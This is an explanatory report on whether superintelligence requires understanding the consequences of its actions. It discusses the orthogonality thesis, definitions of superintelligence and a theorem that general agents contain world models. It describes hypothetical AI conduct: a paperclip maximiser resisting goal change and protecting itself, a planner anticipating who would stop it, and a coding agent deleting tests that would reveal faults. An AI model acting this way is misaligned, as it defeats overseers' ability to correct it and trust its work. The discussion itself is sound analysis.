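# Does Superintelligence Require Understanding the Consequences of One's Own Actions?

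## What do "superintelligence", "final goal" and "understanding" mean here?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Such a mind is hypothetical and is usually pictured as a computer system. Researchers who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence often illustrate them with a superintelligence that destroys everything on Earth to make paperclips. A common objection is that such a machine would have to be stupid, because it would not understand what it was doing. The usual reply is that it could foresee every effect of its actions and not care.

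Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, sides with the objectors. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he called stories like these "self-refuting" because they require an AI clever enough to turn one element into another and alter people's brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it would cause a disaster by misunderstanding something simple. In a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he called such systems "artificially stupid".

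The opposite view appears in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. The entry grants that the behaviour may look like "super-stupidity". It says the behaviour would be stupid in a human, because humans want life, love and variety, and a universe of paperclips contains none of these. But a machine that wants only paperclips has not failed at anything it was trying to do. The dispute continues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), which treats the story as better evidence about human intuitions and fears than about AI.

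Both sides lean on the word "understand", and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### Final goals and paperclips

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips make a good example because hardly anyone has feelings about them. The Alignment Forum's editors trace the idea to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a version that resists every attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

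A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means to a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out a tax return, which people do because failing to would get in the way of things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A paperclip maximiser would have many instrumental goals, such as doing physics and perhaps being pleasant to its programmers for a few years. It would probably also protect itself, even if it placed no value on its own survival, because it couldn't make paperclips if it no longer existed. It might pursue these goals for a long time before making any paperclips.

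An instrumental goal is mistaken if achieving it won't serve its purpose. If someone files a form to avoid a fine, but filing it won't prevent the fine, then filing it is a mistake that more knowledge would correct. A final goal is not a means to anything else, so it can't be mistaken in this way. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can be mistaken in some other way that a very intelligent mind would be bound to notice.

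Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia-style article on AI safety, supports the reply with a thought experiment. Aliens arrive and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and searching for a plan that yields many, and they would still remember to eat. The paperclip maximiser does the same thinking without the payment, so the thinking cannot be beyond its ability.

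This argument seems right about planning but is weaker about reflection. The paid human never has to ask whether paperclips are worth wanting, because the money is reason enough to make them. A mind that wants paperclips for their own sake might one day ask. If it could keep wanting them only by being unable to see how pointless they were, that blind spot might make it less intelligent in other ways. The Arbital article says that discovering this would disprove its strong claim.

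### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the paperclip story is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

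The two uses of "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, if it can rewrite itself, may not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is a limit as well, since the thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may be hard to build or unlikely to come about. (Other writers have defended both weaker and stronger versions.)

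Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than the word often suggests. This report calls it instrumental intelligence. Some critics of the thesis instead mean general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities, which they think includes judging goals. Definitions of superintelligence vary in a similar way. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels, while *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes surpassing humans in all capacities and mentions economic, scientific and military ones.

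Pinker accepts much of this. Pinker wrote in the 2019 essay, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and said in the Quillette interview that "motivation is independent of calculation". These statements are close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's charge of stupidity rests on the further claims that intelligence consists in balancing conflicting goals and that it includes working out what a speaker means.

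The point about speakers is a good objection to a machine that is asked for paperclips and takes the request too literally. It is weaker against the version Yudkowsky has since said he intended, in which the builders were aiming at some other goal and the machine's internal processes settled on a pointless one, so there was no order to misread. As for balancing goals, a machine with a single final goal still has hundreds of instrumental goals competing for its time and materials, and it may balance them very well.

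### Four senses of understanding

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to plan a power supply for a region. The system plans to dam a river, and its simulation of the valley shows a village under water. The system goes ahead. (Pinker's essay describes a similar case, in which an AI maintains the water level behind a dam and floods a town.) Afterwards people say that the system did not understand what it was doing. They could mean at least four things.

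They could mean that the system did not know the village would flood. Predictive understanding is knowing what will happen if one acts in a given way. A system gets it from a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict the results of possible actions. In this case the system has predictive understanding, at least about the water, because it can predict the depth at each front door, hour by hour. It would lack that understanding if its map were thirty years old and showed a meadow where the village now stands, but this would be ordinary ignorance, which a new map would correct.

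The system's own computers might be in a building on the valley floor. Suppose its simulation predicts the flooding of the village to the centimetre but treats the system as an observer outside the valley. On the third day, the water reaches the building and the system stops working, leaving the sluice gates half open with nobody controlling them. Its predictions were good except about itself. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, so its own actions can change or destroy it, and it needs predictive understanding that includes itself. The effects on itself may also be indirect. If the engineers will respond to the flooded village by shutting the system down, that is also a consequence of building the dam, and a forecast that covers only the flood omits it.

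A person at the inquiry might still say that the system did not understand what it was doing, even though it knew that three hundred people would drown and that its own computers would stay dry. This person means moral understanding, which is knowing that an outcome is good or bad, right or wrong, and grasping why. The system might predict, word for word, the speeches in which people will call the flood an atrocity. But predicting a moral verdict is different from reaching one, just as an atheist can predict the rulings of a religious court very well and believe none of them. To have moral understanding, the system would have to know that drowning the villagers is wrong, and that it is wrong because of what happens to them rather than because it breaches some planning rule.

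Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths to know. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a system with perfect forecasts but no moral understanding is ignorant of those truths. Otherwise, the system may differ from its critics without being ignorant of anything.

The last possibility is that the system did not know what drowning is like. It would then lack experiential understanding, which is knowing what an outcome is like for those who undergo it. The system might predict how long each person will struggle and when each heart will stop without ever having felt fear, cold or anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system lacks knowledge about the flood or only an experience. If it lacks knowledge, even a perfect predictor could be missing something about the consequences of its actions.

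It also seems possible to have experiential understanding without moral understanding, or the reverse. A torturer may know very well what pain is like and see nothing wrong in causing it, while someone born unable to feel pain can know that causing it is wrong.

"It did not understand" can therefore mean that a system relied on an old map, left itself out of its forecast, lacked moral judgement, or had no experience of suffering. A better map would not fix the last two problems, and lessons in ethics would not have stopped the system that flooded its own computers.

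### Understanding a consequence and caring about it

None of the four is the same thing as caring, in the sense of letting what one understands affect what one does. The textbook model of a rational agent shows the gap for prediction. The agent scores each action $a$ by adding up, over all possible outcomes $o$, the probability of the outcome given the action times the value the agent places on it:

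$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. The agent's predictions are all in $P$, and its preferences are all in the utility function $U$.

Suppose a dam in the valley would yield 100 units of power and certainly drown 300 people, while a dam further upstream would yield 90 units and drown nobody. If $U$ counts only power, the valley dam scores higher, 100 to 90. If $U$ also subtracts one unit for each death, the valley dam scores −200 and the upstream dam still scores 90. Both calculations use the same forecasts. A system that builds the valley dam because its $U$ counts only power has already predicted the deaths, so telling it about them again would not change its choice.

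Something similar may be true even of consequences that an agent knows from experience. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a pleasure-seeker who cares about the quality of every future experience except those that fall on a future Tuesday. This person prefers the prospect of agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, the agony matters to them as much as it would to anyone. They therefore know what suffering is like and can foresee it, but still plan to undergo it. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the person need not be unintelligent. The example shows that the description of such a mind makes sense, but not that such a mind could exist.

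The model assumes that knowing and caring are separate, but some philosophers deny that this holds for moral knowledge. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation or reason to act accordingly. Externalism denies this. If the internalists are right that the judgement brings motivation, then a system that truly judged the flood to be wrong could not be wholly indifferent to it. It might still build the dam, because the motivation could be very weak, and Bostrom points out that a strong enough standing desire could override it.

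If superintelligence requires moral understanding, and moral understanding always brings enough motivation to override other motives, then a superintelligence with terrible goals is impossible. The orthogonality thesis would fail at the highest levels of intelligence, and making machines more intelligent would, past some point, make them good. If either supposition is false, that guarantee disappears. Bostrom's 2003 paper accepts something close to the first supposition but not the second. It holds that a superintelligence could do ethics better than humans, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motives. If superintelligence requires only prediction, the planner in the valley could have any level of intelligence and still flood the village, and a superintelligent planner would also be very good at predicting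 who would try to stop it.

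## Do definitions of superintelligence include wisdom and moral judgement?

If superintelligence by definition includes moral understanding, the system that flooded the village was not superintelligent, however good its forecasts were. The main definitions of superintelligence and similar terms since the 1960s all require skill at prediction, or at things that seem to depend on it. They differ much more on moral understanding, and some are too vague to show whether they require it.

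### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Science and engineering are intellectual activities too, and nobody can do them well without predicting results. Good also thought that a theory of intelligence must deal with the probabilities of events that have never happened, because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. His machine would therefore need a lot of predictive understanding.

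Whether Good's ultraintelligent machine would need moral understanding depends on whether ethics is an intellectual activity. If it is, the machine would surpass every moral philosopher at ethics. Good did not draw this conclusion, and he did not assume that such a clever machine would be safe. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He would not have needed this condition if docility came with intelligence. He also suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value someone had put at 100,000 million pounds. He added "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do enormous harm instead of enormous good.

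### General wisdom and paperclips

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in almost every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Bostrom's 2003 paper gives nearly the same list. Neither paper defines wisdom. People often call someone wise for knowing what is worth doing as well as how to do it. If Bostrom meant this, a superintelligence would judge goals better than any human, and it would be odd for it to devote itself to making paperclips. He might have meant something narrower, such as the ability to give sound answers to hard questions, however one uses those answers.

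The 2003 paper fits the thinner meaning better. In it, Bostrom suggests that people who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome could draw on a superintelligence's skill at ethics, asking it how they would judge the outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it what they really meant by a badly worded request. A machine this good at ethics and at interpreting people seems unlikely to turn the Earth into paperclip factories, yet the same paper gives an example of a superintelligence doing that.

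Bostrom saw no conflict because he thought of ethical reasoning as a skill, and thought that a machine's top goal determines how it uses its skills. A paperclip maximiser could write the best book on ethics in history because doing so would help it get more steel, without acting on anything in the book. Bostrom also argued that the machine would have no reason to replace its top goal, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If a paperclip maximiser considered turning itself into a machine that cares about people, it would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips and reject it. Bostrom used this argument to show that a friendly machine would choose to stay friendly, but it applies equally to a paperclip maximiser.

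The argument depends on the machine having a clearly identified top goal. Bostrom said that humans often have no such goal, only a shifting mixture of drives and ideals, so the reasoning need not apply to them. He gave this as a reason to build superintelligences with an explicit top goal. The 2003 paper does not rule out that if engineers built one with a looser mixture of motives, its conclusions about ethics might change its goals.

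### Narrowing the word, then widening it

In his 2009 answer to Edge's question *What Will Change Everything?*, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. By 2012 he had narrowed the term to prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

Bostrom explained in the 2012 paper that he avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a sense that includes responding correctly to objective reasons. Even if there were moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and act on, he would still call an agent very intelligent if it excelled at prediction and planning but lacked whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. His definition therefore makes predictive understanding essential and moral understanding optional. This is a stipulation, and it gives no evidence that a real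 mind could have predictive understanding without moral understanding.

The 2014 definition, with its "virtually all domains of interest", is closer to the one from 1998. People can reason about ethics well or badly, so ethics looks like a domain in which a superintelligence would greatly exceed them. But "virtually" allows exceptions, and ethics might be one. Other parts of the 2014 book suggest that Bostrom did not think so. He considered giving a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and relying on its superior abilities to work out what that is. As in 2003, he expected it to have the ability but thought that someone would have to supply the goal. (The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that the book uses three different conceptions of intelligence.)

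Bostrom's 1998 paper and 2014 book both leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The book also leaves open whether it would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things in the world rather than internal states that merely behave as if they were. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could therefore lack any experiential understanding.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, objects in *Consciousness* that a definition covering practically every field cannot leave open whether a superintelligence is conscious. This objection would be strong if doing well in some important field required having experiences, but it isn't obvious that any field requires this. A machine could write a moving novel about grief if it could predict which sentences move people. It might still not know what grief is like, but that knowledge may not be a performance we can rank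 against a human's.

### A formula for intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered a mathematical definition of intelligence, with superintelligence at the top of its scale. They began with definitions by psychologists. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, had identified intelligence with "judgement, otherwise called good sense". Robert Sternberg had described it as skill at getting whatever one wants in life, which for some people is good grades and for others is success at basketball. Legg and Hutter looked for what such definitions share and concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across "a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

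$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule for producing an observation and a reward after each action, where the reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward is never more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect in $\mu$.

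$K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that could expect a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.1 + 0.0125, or 0.1125. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, and no computer can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out $K$ in every case. (The same is true of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.)

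The only part of the formula that depends on the agent is $V$, which measures only reward. The valley with the dam could be set up in two ways. In one, the planner's reward depends only on how much power it produces. In the other, the reward also falls with every death. A planner with a high score has to do well in both, so it floods the village in the first valley and spares it in the second. A planner that refused on principle to drown anyone would earn less reward in the first valley and no more in the second, so it would be slightly less intelligent by this measure.

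Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a machine that cared only about paperclips would also lose points in every environment that rewarded something else, unless it expected that pursuing that reward would get it more paperclips later. The formula describes an agent that will work for any reward, rather than one with a strange goal of its own. It therefore gives the orthogonality thesis less support than it first seems to, since Legg and Hutter designed it to separate intelligence from any particular goal.

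The formula does not require perfect foresight either, so an agent can be highly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense and still be wrong about a consequence it had no way to foresee. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, and the man takes out a gun and shoots him. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given the evidence.

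They also hold that an agent's understanding of what it is doing matters only if it measurably affects the agent's performance, and they take the same view of consciousness and emotion. Moral understanding would therefore count only if it helped an agent collect more reward across many environments, and the score would then reflect it without any explicit mention of ethics.

### Outperforming humans at every task

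More recent definitions tend to compare machines with people task by task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and says many leading AI companies aim to build it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, which a group of scientists and public figures launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories evidently don't think that outperforming everyone at cognitive tasks would guarantee good behaviour, even if some of those tasks are moral ones.

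It is hard to say what outperforming people at a moral task would involve. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines superhuman AI in a similar way. Such an AI would, for example, write the most successful novels and motivate employees better than anyone else. Where quality has no clear scale, as in art, most people would have to agree that its work is among the very best. A machine could pass this kind of test for ethics by predicting which advice people would find wise, so a performance-based definition can require superhuman moral advice without requiring moral understanding.

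In *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), Shang Lu draws a much stronger conclusion from such a definition. Lu uses a scale developed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, on which a superintelligence outperforms 100% of humans across a wide range of tasks. The scale rates what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Lu adds the premise that morality is a cognitive task, and infers that a superintelligence would have moral capacities no human could match.

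Lu names three of these capacities. Moral reasoning includes working out one's own moral principles, not only applying those supplied by someone else. Moral intentionality is intending to do what is right according to those principles. Moral reflection is noticing inconsistencies in one's principles and revising them. Lu does not require a machine to be conscious to have any of them.

Reasoning and reflection seem to be tasks that one can do better or worse. Intending to do right is harder to count as a task, because it is a motive. A person who could easily form good intentions but doesn't has not shown a lack of ability. If superintelligence includes good intentions by definition, Lu's conclusion follows, but only because Lu has counted a motive as a task.

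Lu also argues that a superintelligence could avoid the common human failing of judging an act to be wrong and doing it anyway. It could derive every decision from a single utility function, so that no lesser goal could override its moral intentions. This may be true, but the same design would protect any other goal equally well, including a paperclip maximiser's goal of making paperclips. Lu also allows that humans and machines might agree on few moral questions, and that either side could be badly mistaken.

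### Wisdom as something separate

Edward Chang (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, takes the opposite view in *Architectural Wisdom*, arguing that superintelligence would not automatically bring wisdom. He treats intelligence as the ability to pursue a given goal and wisdom as the ability to judge whether anyone should pursue it at all. A wise system would openly settle some questions before acting, including how far ahead to look, whose interests to count and which losses would be irreversible. Chang thinks engineers have to build wisdom as a separate layer under human control.

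Chang considers the objection that enough intelligence produces wisdom on its own, and calls it the "intelligence-completeness thesis". On this view, a very intelligent agent would look far ahead and avoid irreversible losses because doing so helps with almost any goal. Chang replies that more skill at pursuing a goal doesn't give a system the authority to question it, and that a perfectly intelligent paperclip maximiser would never ask whether paperclips were worth making. Chang also argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that the thesis is true.

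Neither reply should persuade someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis, since both assume it. Chang's evidence from current systems relies less on the thesis. Language models have become far more capable within a few years, yet they still flatter users and state falsehoods. However, this is weak evidence about what would happen at much higher levels of ability.

One of Chang's examples supports the objection. Someone tells a coding agent to clean up a software project, and the agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. Chang calls this intelligence without wisdom. But the user wanted working software, and an agent that better understood this and the purpose of the tests would have kept them. This seems to be a failure of prediction and interpretation, which more intelligence could fix. The same is true of much of what Chang says about looking ahead and avoiding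 irreversible losses. Deciding whose interests to count is different, because the planner in the valley can look a thousand years ahead and still leave the villagers out of its calculation.

The table shows what each definition implies for the two kinds of understanding.

| Definition | Predictive understanding | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes, as part of science and engineering | Only if ethics is an intellectual activity |
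| Bostrom, 1998 and 2003 | Yes | Yes, so far as reasoning can answer moral questions, but with no guarantee of good motives |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | So far as it increases reward | So far as it increases reward |
| Bostrom, 2012 (intelligence) | Yes, by definition | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Probably, unless ethics is one of the exceptions |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Yes | Only if moral judgement is a cognitive task |
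| Lu, 2026 | Yes | Yes, and good intentions by the machine's own principles |
| Chang, 2026 | Yes | No, engineers must add wisdom separately |

### Does the word matter?

One reply is that a powerful machine with a terrible goal would be dangerous whatever people called it. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that questions about whether a system is rational or morally justified should not lead people to overlook very powerful systems that fail those tests. Legg and Hutter likewise said that a machine with a high score on their measure would be impressively powerful and flexible, whether or not anyone thought the score measured intelligence.

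The reply defeats one bad argument, that superintelligence includes moral goodness by definition and so would never turn people into paperclips. The conclusion follows, but defining the word this way makes nobody safer. Similarly, defining a doctor as a person who heals would imply that no doctor has ever poisoned a patient, even though people with medical degrees have done so.

However, renaming the dangerous machine does not show that it could exist. The reply assumes that a system could be superhuman at prediction and planning while lacking moral understanding, or while having it and not caring. Some critics doubt this because they suspect that a mind able to find and correct its deepest mistakes about physics would also examine its goals and give up the pointless ones. If they are right, such a machine could not exist. Whether they are right depends on how these abilities work, which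 a definition cannot settle.

The reply also makes it easy to change definitions in the middle of an argument. Someone can use a broad definition, under which a machine outdoes humans at everything, including persuasion and politics, to show that it would be powerful, and then use a narrow one that covers only prediction and planning to show that it could lack moral understanding. To show that a single machine could be both, they have to argue that its power would not depend on the abilities the narrow definition leaves out. This is plausible for persuasion, since a machine could manipulate people by predicting their behavior, but it still needs an argument.

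The definition also matters when people write rules about superintelligence. Suppose a government adopted the 2025 statement's wording in a law banning AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company might then build a system that was superhuman at engineering, strategy and persuasion but had worse moral judgement than an ordinary adult. If moral judgement is a cognitive task, as Lu holds, the company could argue that the ban did not cover the system.

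## Can a system reach goals in general without predicting what its actions do?

Some useful machines work without predicting anything. The float valve in a toilet cistern shuts off the water when the float rises to a certain height, and no part of it represents a flooded bathroom. Most definitions of superintelligence, however, rest on the assumption that a system must predict well to perform well. If a much more elaborate version of the valve could do everything a superintelligence does, then a superintelligence could drown the people in a village without having predicted that it would.

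### Two ways to build an agent

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and runs AMI Labs, contrasts two agent designs in the lecture slides *World Models* (2026). In one, the agent has a policy, a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. In the other, the agent searches over several actions, uses a world model to predict what each would lead to, and takes the one whose predicted result best fits its goal.

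A policy for a dam might be a long list of instructions such as "when the water reaches ten metres, open the gate halfway". A planner would instead simulate the next few days with the gate shut, half open and fully open, and compare the results.

The difference matters most when the goal changes. If the engineers start worrying about drought instead of floods, the planner can use the same simulation to look for a different result, but somebody has to rewrite the list of instructions. Animals seem to do some planning of this kind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that have learned a maze can take shortcuts they have never walked.

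Someone could still try to write a policy that covers every goal as well as every situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that react to what they sense without representing it internally. If Brooks was right, engineers might reach human-level AI or beyond without building a machine that can predict the effects of its actions.

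### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals with many steps must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers put one there.

The theorem is about a simplified world called a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time. The agent sees the whole state at every step. It can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so no action is irreversible. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities, accurate to within some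 margin.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. These simple goals can be combined into sequences, such as reaching the kitchen eventually, then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that succeeds either by carrying out a series of repairs on a broken machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

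The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction, $1-\delta$, of the best chance any agent could have:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all possible policies. This condition bounds the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

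Given such an agent, anyone can estimate each transition probability, or $p$ for short, just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. The error is never more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent gets better (smaller $\delta$) or can handle longer goals (larger $n$).

### Reading a probability from an agent's bets

Suppose the dam has a stiff gate, and the command to open it works 70% of the time. An investigator wants to find out whether the control system's behaviour reflects this fact, but can't look inside the system.

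The investigator gives the system the goal of pressing either a green or a red button and then trying the gate 100 times, closing it again whenever it opens. The system succeeds if it pressed green and the gate opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed red and the gate opens more than $k$ times. Nothing the system does affects how often the gate responds, so its only real decision is which button to press, and that choice is a bet on whether the gate will open more than $k$ times.

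The chances follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings (green) | Chance of more than $k$ openings (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| 68 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 69 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| 70 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| 71 | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| 72 | 70.4% | 29.6% |

A system that always takes the better bet presses red for every $k$ up to 69 and green from 70 onwards. The investigator raises $k$ one step at a time, sees the switch at 70, divides by 100 and gets 0.7. The investigator needs only the first press, so the system never has to finish the hundred tries.

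The match is a little lucky, because 70% of 100 is a whole number. For a perfect agent and 100 tries, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.046 of the truth. With 10,000 tries the guarantee tightens to 0.0046. (A goal with 100 tries has a depth of 201, because each try adds two steps and the button adds one.)

The method also works on mediocre agents. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the system may take the worse bet whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The system could then switch from red to green as early as $k = 68$ or as late as $k = 72$. The investigator's estimate would still lie between 0.68 and 0.72.

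Long goals make this possible because they turn small errors about probability into large failures. A control system that behaves as if the gate works 60% of the time does just as well on a single try as a system with the right figure, since both bet that the gate will open. When the bet is on 100 tries with $k$ at 65, the first system presses green and succeeds about 16% of the time, while the second presses red and succeeds about 84% of the time. No system can reliably achieve such goals without having the probability roughly right.

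Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents that broke the theorem's conditions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the regret bound did not hold. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on agents being competent at everything, although the test environment was far simpler than a river valley.

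### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not cover myopic agents, which the paper defines as agents that pursue only goals their next action will achieve or fail to achieve. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal at all these goals without its choices revealing anything about how large the probabilities of its actions' outcomes are.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. If one valve works 70% of the time and another 60%, it should use the first, and the same is true if they work 7% and 6% of the time. A ranking of its actions for each goal is enough, and that ranking doesn't include the probabilities of success.

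The toilet valve falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, since it has one simple job and no long-term goals. But a superintelligence could not be myopic in this way, because it would have to excel at science, business and war, which all require plans with many steps. Even a paperclip maximiser would have to mine, build and negotiate, and each of these takes a long series of actions. If a system is good at enough such tasks, the theorem's reasoning applies to it, at least approximately.

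### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues say, it does not show that the agent has an explicit model or ever uses one to plan. An agent could place every bet on the gate correctly by looking up each answer in a table with 101 entries, "red" for $k$ from 0 to 69 and "green" for $k$ from 70 to 100. One could read the 70% figure off the table, although looking up an entry involves no calculation. The theorem also does not show whether a system that contains predictions in this sense understands anything.

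But such a table could not cover many goals. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). A table with an entry for each goal would soon need more memory than any physical machine could have. A real system that handled all these goals would have to store the information more compactly and work out its answers from it, which is closer to what people usually mean by having a model.

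The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, which no real agent does. Cifuentes extended it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The extension defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals were defined by what the agent observes, the result could fail. For example, an agent to which every state looks the same could perform perfectly on all such goals while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that, because the test goals have no time limit, moving at random is an optimal way to carry them out once the agent has placed its bet, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

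The assumption that nothing is irreversible is just as important. The procedure works because the agent can try the gate repeatedly. The theorem does not directly cover irreversible actions, such as drowning a village, which are the ones people fear most from a superintelligence. A system that accurately predicts thousands of repeatable things would probably also predict the results of at least some actions it can take only once, because the same physics governs both. But this inference rests on how prediction usually works and is not part of the proof.

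An agent can also be excellent at every goal it normally faces without knowing that its actions could cause a rare disaster. Suppose that opening the gate has a one in a thousand chance of cracking the dam. An agent that has to bet on the number of cracks in 100 openings should bet on none, because that bet has about a 90% chance of being right. It should make the same bet if cracks are impossible, so the investigator will estimate the risk as zero. An optimal agent has to distinguish between the two cases only when its goals involve about 700 openings or more.

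Finally, the world model consists only of probabilities. One of them might be the probability that a certain command leads to a state in which the village is under water, but nothing in the model marks this state as bad. The same probabilities would serve an agent whose goal was to flood the village and one whose goal was to keep it dry. The theorem therefore supports the view that a superintelligence needs predictive understanding without giving any reason to think that it needs moral understanding. (It also treats the agent as standing outside the world it acts on, so it gives no guarantee about predictions of what happens to the agent itself.)

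### LeCun's case against language-model agents

Many of today's AI agents are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and command lines. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun said that almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

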